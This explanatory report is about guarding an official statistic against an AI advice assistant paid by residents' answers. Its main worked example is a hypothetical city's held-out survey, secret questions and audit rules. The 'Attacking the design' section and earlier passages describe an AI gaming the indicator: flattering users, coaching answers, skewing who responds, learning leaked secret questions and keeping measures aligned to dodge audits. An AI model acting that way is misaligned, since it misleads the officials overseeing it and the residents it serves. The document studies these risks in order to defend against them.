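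In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company believed that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score had weakened a restraint on flattery. Before release, users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The flattery was a side effect in a commercial product and involved no official statistic, but a government that paid an AI helpline's developer according to callers' ratings would create the same incentive to train for high ratings.

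### Changing what people want or expect

Residents who stay indoors answer honestly about how safe they feel, and their lives really have changed. The same is true of patients who report being satisfied with longer waits because they have come to expect them. The economist Amartya Sen argued long before modern AI that people in lasting poverty may learn to be content with very little. If satisfaction rises for this reason, the rise is real as a measure of contentment but misleading as a measure of how well a health service works.

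The experiments provide much less evidence about AI systems lowering a population's expectations than about persuasion. They show that an opinion can remain changed for a month, but not that an AI system has caused this broader change, which could be slow enough to look like an ordinary social trend.

Surveys can check fairly cheaply whether respondents' standards have shifted. Besides asking people about their own lives, interviewers describe a few imaginary people and ask respondents to rate them on the same scale. If respondents rate the same description more favourably than last year's respondents did, their standards have probably fallen. In a 2004 study by Gary King and colleagues, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but ratings of the descriptions showed that the Chinese respondents were using a much lower standard. An AI system that knew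 the descriptions could influence those ratings too, so the descriptions should stay secret.

### Protecting the source of the data

The defences differ in which problem they address, and several are expensive:

| Defence | Fake respondents | Persuaded respondents | Changed lives or expectations | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of addresses | Stops people from signing up in bulk | No help | No help | Moderate; many households don't answer |
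| Interviews in person | Stops nearly all | Little help | Little help | High; people may want to please the interviewer |
| Physical measurements | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem | Shows physical changes, but not their cause | Often high; many things have no physical measure |
| Linked administrative records | Avoids the problem, if the records are sound | Helps where opinions don't affect the record | Partial help | Low per person once linked; privacy, and control of the records |
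| Comparison areas without the system | Helps only if the fakes favour the served areas | Shows the total effect | Shows the total effect | Low if the system is spreading gradually; people may use it anyway |

A bot can't volunteer for a sample of addresses, and Westwood considers such samples probably immune to his attack. British Social Attitudes, the survey that contradicted the churchgoing revival, chooses addresses at random but has collected most answers online since 2020, so an invited household could still ask an AI agent to complete the questionnaire. That household would add only one false response, whereas someone with thousands of panel accounts could add dozens.

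Records can also mislead when people's lives change. If residents stay at home after dark, hospitals will treat fewer assault injuries and the city will look safer. A count of people on the streets at night would show that fewer were going out, and the city could then calculate injuries per hour spent outside. An AI assistant that closes repair requests shouldn't supply the figure for completed repairs.

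Comparison areas are most useful together with a measure that persuasion can't affect. Suppose an assistant manages streetlight repairs in randomly chosen districts. The share of residents who say the council fixed a reported light within a week rises by 9 points there and 2 points elsewhere. Outside inspectors who check a sample of the lights find rises of 4 points and 1 point. The assistant therefore seems to have improved repairs by 3 points and residents' reports by 7, so about 4 of those 7 points are inflation.

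The number of districts limits the precision of this comparison. If changes in residents' reports vary between districts with a standard deviation of 3 points for unrelated reasons, ten districts of each kind give a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/10} \approx 1.3$ points. Effects smaller than about 2.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Forty districts of each kind would halve that threshold. Interviewing more people in the same twenty districts would help much less.

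Falling response rates weaken even the best surveys. The US household survey behind the unemployment rate got answers from about 90% of eligible households in the early 2010s and under 70% by 2025, and the response rate for Britain's equivalent fell much lower. When few people answer, an AI system can move the result by changing who does. Suppose 60% of residents are satisfied with their council, and 20% of both satisfied and dissatisfied residents answer its survey. If reminders from an AI assistant raise the response rate among satisfied residents to 24%, reported satisfaction rises to 64%, although nobody has changed their mind. If 80% of both groups had been answering, the same four-point increase would have moved the result to only 61%.

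## A worked design for protecting one indicator

A hypothetical city with 20 districts and 300,000 households pays a company £5 million a year for an AI assistant that advises residents on work and benefits. It also pays the company a £50,000 bonus for each percentage-point rise in the share of residents who say they could meet an unexpected bill. All the details of the city are made up, but the response rates and design effects below come from real surveys, and the costs are estimates based on real prices.

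The city has to design the indicator's protection before the service starts, because later everyone will know which choices would help or hurt the company.

### The decision and the question

The city begins by writing down the decision that depends on the indicator. In two years the council will either renew the contract and extend the service to every district, or end the service. To decide, the council needs to know whether the service leaves residents better able to cope with a financial shock. It doesn't need results for individual districts, so nobody will publish them.

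The next step is to settle the wording, which can matter as much as the service. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 63% of American adults would pay an unexpected $400 expense with cash, savings or a credit card paid off at the next statement. Yet 70% said they could pay at least $500 from savings. Some people evidently have the money but would rather not spend it. A company that quietly changed "would" to "could" might gain seven points, worth £350,000, without helping anyone.

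Only 12% said they couldn't pay the $400 by any means, so a question that counted borrowing would start at about 88%. And 15% would put the expense on a credit card and pay it off over time, which suggests the city could easily raise the figure by helping people get credit cards. The city therefore asks, "Could you pay an unexpected bill of £400 today from your own money, without borrowing or selling anything?"

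The city bases its headline measure on an existing annual check, in which adults confirm their household details. In the year before launch, the council's online form for this check also asked about the £400 bill. The assistant now carries out the check and asks the question in the districts it serves. Nearly everyone answers and it costs almost nothing, but the company's bonus depends on the answers, which its own system collects.

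The held-out measure is a survey that collects answers to the same question by a different method. Letters go to randomly chosen addresses, and people reply online or on paper. Interviewers would make it harder for residents to let an AI system answer for them, but they cost more and might not raise the response rate much. The Welsh Government uses interviewers for its national survey, offers a £15 voucher, and gets answers from 18.7% of eligible people.

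### The custodian, the sample and the secret questions

The city appoints a university survey unit as custodian for five years and pays it from a fund that the council can't cut during that time. The unit may not do any other work for the company or for the department that manages the contract. It draws the samples, keeps the secret questions and decides whether the results justify an audit.

The custodian wants 2,000 responses a year from districts with the service and 2,000 from districts still waiting for it. DCMS's *Community and Engagement Survey October to December 2025* (2026), a large survey by Britain's culture department that offered a £10 voucher, got responses from 14.5% of adults and about one usable response for every four addresses. At that rate, the custodian should plan to write to 16,000 addresses a year.

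A year earlier, DCMS's *Community Life Survey 2024/25* (2025) had a higher response rate of 19.9%, or about one response for every three addresses. The newer online questionnaire typically takes 33 minutes instead of 25, which may explain some of the fall. A ten-minute city survey might do better, but the custodian shouldn't count on it. A Canadian survey on household finances by EKOS Research Associates (2024) got 11%. The Federal Reserve's rate was 4.1% after counting everyone who declined to join its online panel.

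Because response rates are hard to predict, the custodian draws spare addresses at the start and divides them into random batches, as DCMS did. If too few people reply, it writes to another batch, so nobody chooses which streets make up the shortfall. The custodian also spreads the letters over the whole year so that there is no survey season to prepare for.

The £400 question can't be secret, since the assistant asks it too. The custodian therefore adds two sets of questions that the company doesn't see:

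- A secure block stays the same every year, so that it can link the years. It asks how people paid their last real unexpected bill, and what is the largest bill they could pay from savings.
- A rotating set covers published topics such as rent arrears, unpaid bills and skipped dental care. Each respondent gets a random third of it.

The question about a real bill should apply to about 1,200 people in a sample of 2,000, since the Federal Reserve found that 59% of adults had faced at least one major unexpected expense in the past year. If the custodian has to reword a question, it can give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample for a year. The Federal Reserve did this in 2025 with its question about savings, and the two versions gave 68% and 70%, too close to distinguish.

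Rotation can also cause mistakes. In the 2024/25 Community Life Survey, a programming error left 10,941 online respondents without the set of questions they should have received. The custodian should check the allocation in the first few days of fieldwork.

### Who sees what, and where the service starts

| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Council, company and public | Both headline figures, their margins of error, and whether an audit will follow | On one date a year, fixed a year ahead |
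| Six named staff at the custodian | Secret questions, sampled addresses and individual answers | Throughout |
| Auditors | Conversations with the assistant, training records and matched answers | Only after an audit starts |

The contract bars the company from putting held-out results into a training score or using them to choose between versions of the assistant. The company will know the results once they are published, so a week before publication it must also name the version it will run for the coming year. It can still fix faults, but must log each change.

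The custodian then picks ten districts at random to get the service immediately. The other ten wait two years and serve as the comparison. Residents of the waiting districts can fairly complain that they are missing out on useful advice. The complaint is weaker if the company couldn't have launched everywhere at once.

### The numbers after one year

| | Year before launch | First year | Change |
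|---|---|---|---|
| Service records, districts with the assistant | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Held-out survey of 2,000, same districts | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Held-out survey of 2,000, waiting districts | 60% | 61% | +1 |

To judge the difference between 8 and 2, the custodian needs the survey's design effect, which is the ratio of an estimate's sampling variance in this survey to its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. The design effect usually exceeds 1 because some groups reply less often than others. Statisticians give those groups' answers extra weight, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. With a design effect of 1.5, 2,000 responses are as informative as $2{,}000/1.5 \approx 1{,}333$ from a simple random sample.

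The Federal Reserve's survey had a design effect of 1.14. Sport England's *Technical information* gives a design factor of about 1.25 for a survey of 172,000 people, after allowing for oversampling of small areas. The design factor is the number by which the margins of error are multiplied, and its square is the design effect, here about 1.56. A design effect of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for the city.

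The 95% margin of error for the change in the served districts is then

$$1.96\sqrt{1.5\left(\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{2000}+\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{2000}\right)} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points. The survey is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 5.7.

The city must start an audit whenever the reported gain is above the top of that range, so nobody has to accuse the company of anything. The reported gain of eight is above 5.7, so the city starts an audit and holds back the £400,000 bonus until it ends. If the records were perfectly accurate, chance alone would set off an audit about one year in 40.

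This rule works only because nearly every adult in the served districts answers the assistant. If only a quarter of them did, a real gain of 8 points among that quarter would raise the figure for all residents by 2 points, which is what the survey found. A city where fewer people use the service should multiply the reported gain by the share of residents it covers before applying the rule.

The waiting districts improved by 1 point without the assistant, so the best estimate of its effect is 1 point, with a margin of error of at least 5.2 points. An effect of 8 points is still unlikely.

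### What four times the sample would buy

| | 2,000 responses per group | 8,000 responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the change in one group | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Inflation that the rule would catch 80% of the time | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Margin of error for the effect of the service | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Addresses to write to each year | 16,000 | 64,000 |
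| Cost each year | £160,000 | £460,000 |

With 2,000 responses, the city can tell that 8 points is too high but not whether residents are better off. If 8,000 responses showed the same 2-point rise, it would have just enough evidence to conclude that they are. It still couldn't credit the assistant, because an effect of 1 point would be well within the margin of error.

The costs are a guess based on real prices. Contracts Finder (2023), the UK government's register of contracts, lists £6.7 million for two years of the Community Life Survey, or about £19 per planned response. The Contracts Finder (2025) notice for the survey's successor lists £3.5 million, or about £18 per planned response. Neither notice specifies whether its figure includes the £10 vouchers, and both surveys are so large that design and management add little to the price per response.

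A city would notice those costs much more. *Survey Costs* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) defines fixed costs as those specific to one survey that don't grow directly with its sample size, and reports that practitioners often find them a large part of the budget. The table assumes £60,000 of fixed costs and £25 per response, so four times the sample costs a little under three times as much. Actual quotes could be far from these figures. Olson, Stevenson and colleagues (2024) found that the cost per response varied substantially even among surveys from just two academic centres.

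The larger survey costs an extra £300,000 a year and would mainly catch inflation of 2.6 to 5.3 points. Inflation of that size is worth £130,000 to £265,000 in bonuses, so the larger survey isn't worth buying every year to protect the bonus. The renewal decision involves £5 million a year and may justify the extra cost. The city could run the large survey before launch and again before the renewal vote, with the small one in between.

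### What the audit examines

The auditors start with innocent explanations. The assistant may have asked most people in April, just after benefits went up, while the survey ran all year. The auditors can check this by comparing answers from the same month. People may also answer a chat assistant differently than they would the council's old form, or the assistant may have paraphrased the question. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, warns that some results from its survey can't be compared directly from year to year because of small changes to the questions.

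Nonresponse can distort the figure even more. Suppose that before launch, 90% of adults in the served districts answered the £400 question and 60% of those said yes, which is 54 of every 100 adults. If ten of the 36 who said no stop answering, the share saying yes rises to 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. This produces almost the whole reported gain without any change in anyone's finances. These people may have stopped answering because they were embarrassed, or because the assistant made the check tedious for anyone in difficulty.

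The survey could be wrong instead. The auditors compare this year's respondents with last year's by age, income and neighbourhood to check whether fewer comfortable households replied.

The most powerful test compares what people told the assistant with what the same people told the survey. The custodian asks respondents for permission to match their answers to the company's records, as the Federal Reserve does for credit records. The Federal Reserve offered respondents an extra $5, and 63% agreed. The company gives the custodian all its records, so it never learns whom the custodian sampled.

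Suppose the custodian can match 1,100 people. Of these, 130 told the assistant they could pay the bill but told the survey they couldn't, and 50 did the reverse. The gap is $80/1{,}100$, or 7.3 points, with a margin of error of only about 2.4 points, because comparing people with themselves removes most of the sampling error. Changes in people's finances between the two dates could explain some contradictory answers, but there is no obvious reason for those changes to run so heavily in one direction. The auditors then read the 130 conversations and a random sample of others.

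They also inspect the company's record of everything that entered the training score. What the city does next depends on what they find:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Timing, accidental rewording or a faulty survey explains the gap | The custodian publishes a corrected comparison, and the city pays the bonus on the corrected gain |
| People who can't pay have dropped out of the records | The city counts them as "no" until somebody reaches them |
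| The assistant coached people towards "yes" | The city pays no bonus, the council's own form asks the question again, and the company has to retrain the assistant |
| Held-out results influenced training or the choice of version | The company pays a penalty, and the custodian replaces the secret questions |
| The auditors can't explain the gap | The city publishes both figures with a warning and holds the bonus until a larger survey settles the matter |

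The penalty for coaching applies whether or not anyone intended it.

### Attacking the design

An assistant optimized to earn the bonus would do best to keep the two measures in agreement, because an audit happens only when they differ.

The assistant could concentrate on people who can almost pay. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 18% of adults couldn't have paid $100 from savings, and another 12% could have paid between $100 and $499. If the city is similar, an assistant that moved two-thirds of the second group past the threshold would gain 8 points while doing nothing for the poorest residents. Every answer would be true, and both measures would rise. The secure question about the largest bill people could pay would expose this, because the share who couldn't pay £100 wouldn't fall.

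It could also advise people to stop paying off their credit cards and keep £400 in the bank. At 25% interest, that would cost a household £100 a year. Some of this advice would be sensible because people need cash for emergencies, so an auditor couldn't simply call it gaming. Credit records could show whether debts were growing faster in the served districts, but the council would still have to judge how much debt was too much.

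Persuasion is harder to stop. Someone with £400 in the bank and rent due on Friday could honestly answer the question either way, and the assistant could encourage thousands of such people to think of themselves as able to pay. Both measures would rise, and the gap between served and waiting districts would widen. Answers about how people paid their last real bill should be harder to influence, but they depend on memory and are available only for people who have had such a bill.

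The assistant could also change who answers the survey, by telling residents who were doing well to look out for a letter from the university. If 60% of residents can pay the bill and their response rate rises from 14.5% to 16% while everyone else's stays at 14.5%, the survey will report 62.3%. That error of 2.3 percentage points is slightly larger than the whole rise in the example. Weighting by age or income may not fix this, because DCMS notes that weights correct only for the characteristics they include. The city can forbid the assistant from mentioning the survey, and can search its conversations for breaches.

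Residents may also reveal the secret questions. Some will ask the assistant for help with the letter, or mention that the letter included a question about their broken boiler. The custodian can put an odd, harmless question into a few questionnaires and later test whether it has reached the assistant. If it has, the other questions have probably leaked too.

The remaining weaknesses and costs look like this:

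| Safeguard | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out survey | £160,000 a year | It will often miss inflation of less than about 5 points |
| Secret questions | A few minutes of each respondent's time | Respondents can reveal them |
| Waiting districts | Two years without the service for half the city | Residents may use the assistant through relatives elsewhere |
| One release a year | Slow feedback, even for an honest company | The published figure can still guide next year's version |
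| Matching and audit | Perhaps £100,000 per audit, plus £5 for each person who agrees to matching | People who agree may not be typical |
| Independent custodian | Included in the survey's price | The council can choose a more agreeable one after five years |

In a year with an audit, the city would spend about £270,000, or a little over 5% of the contract. If the assistant helps people, the greater burden falls on residents of the ten districts that have to wait for it.
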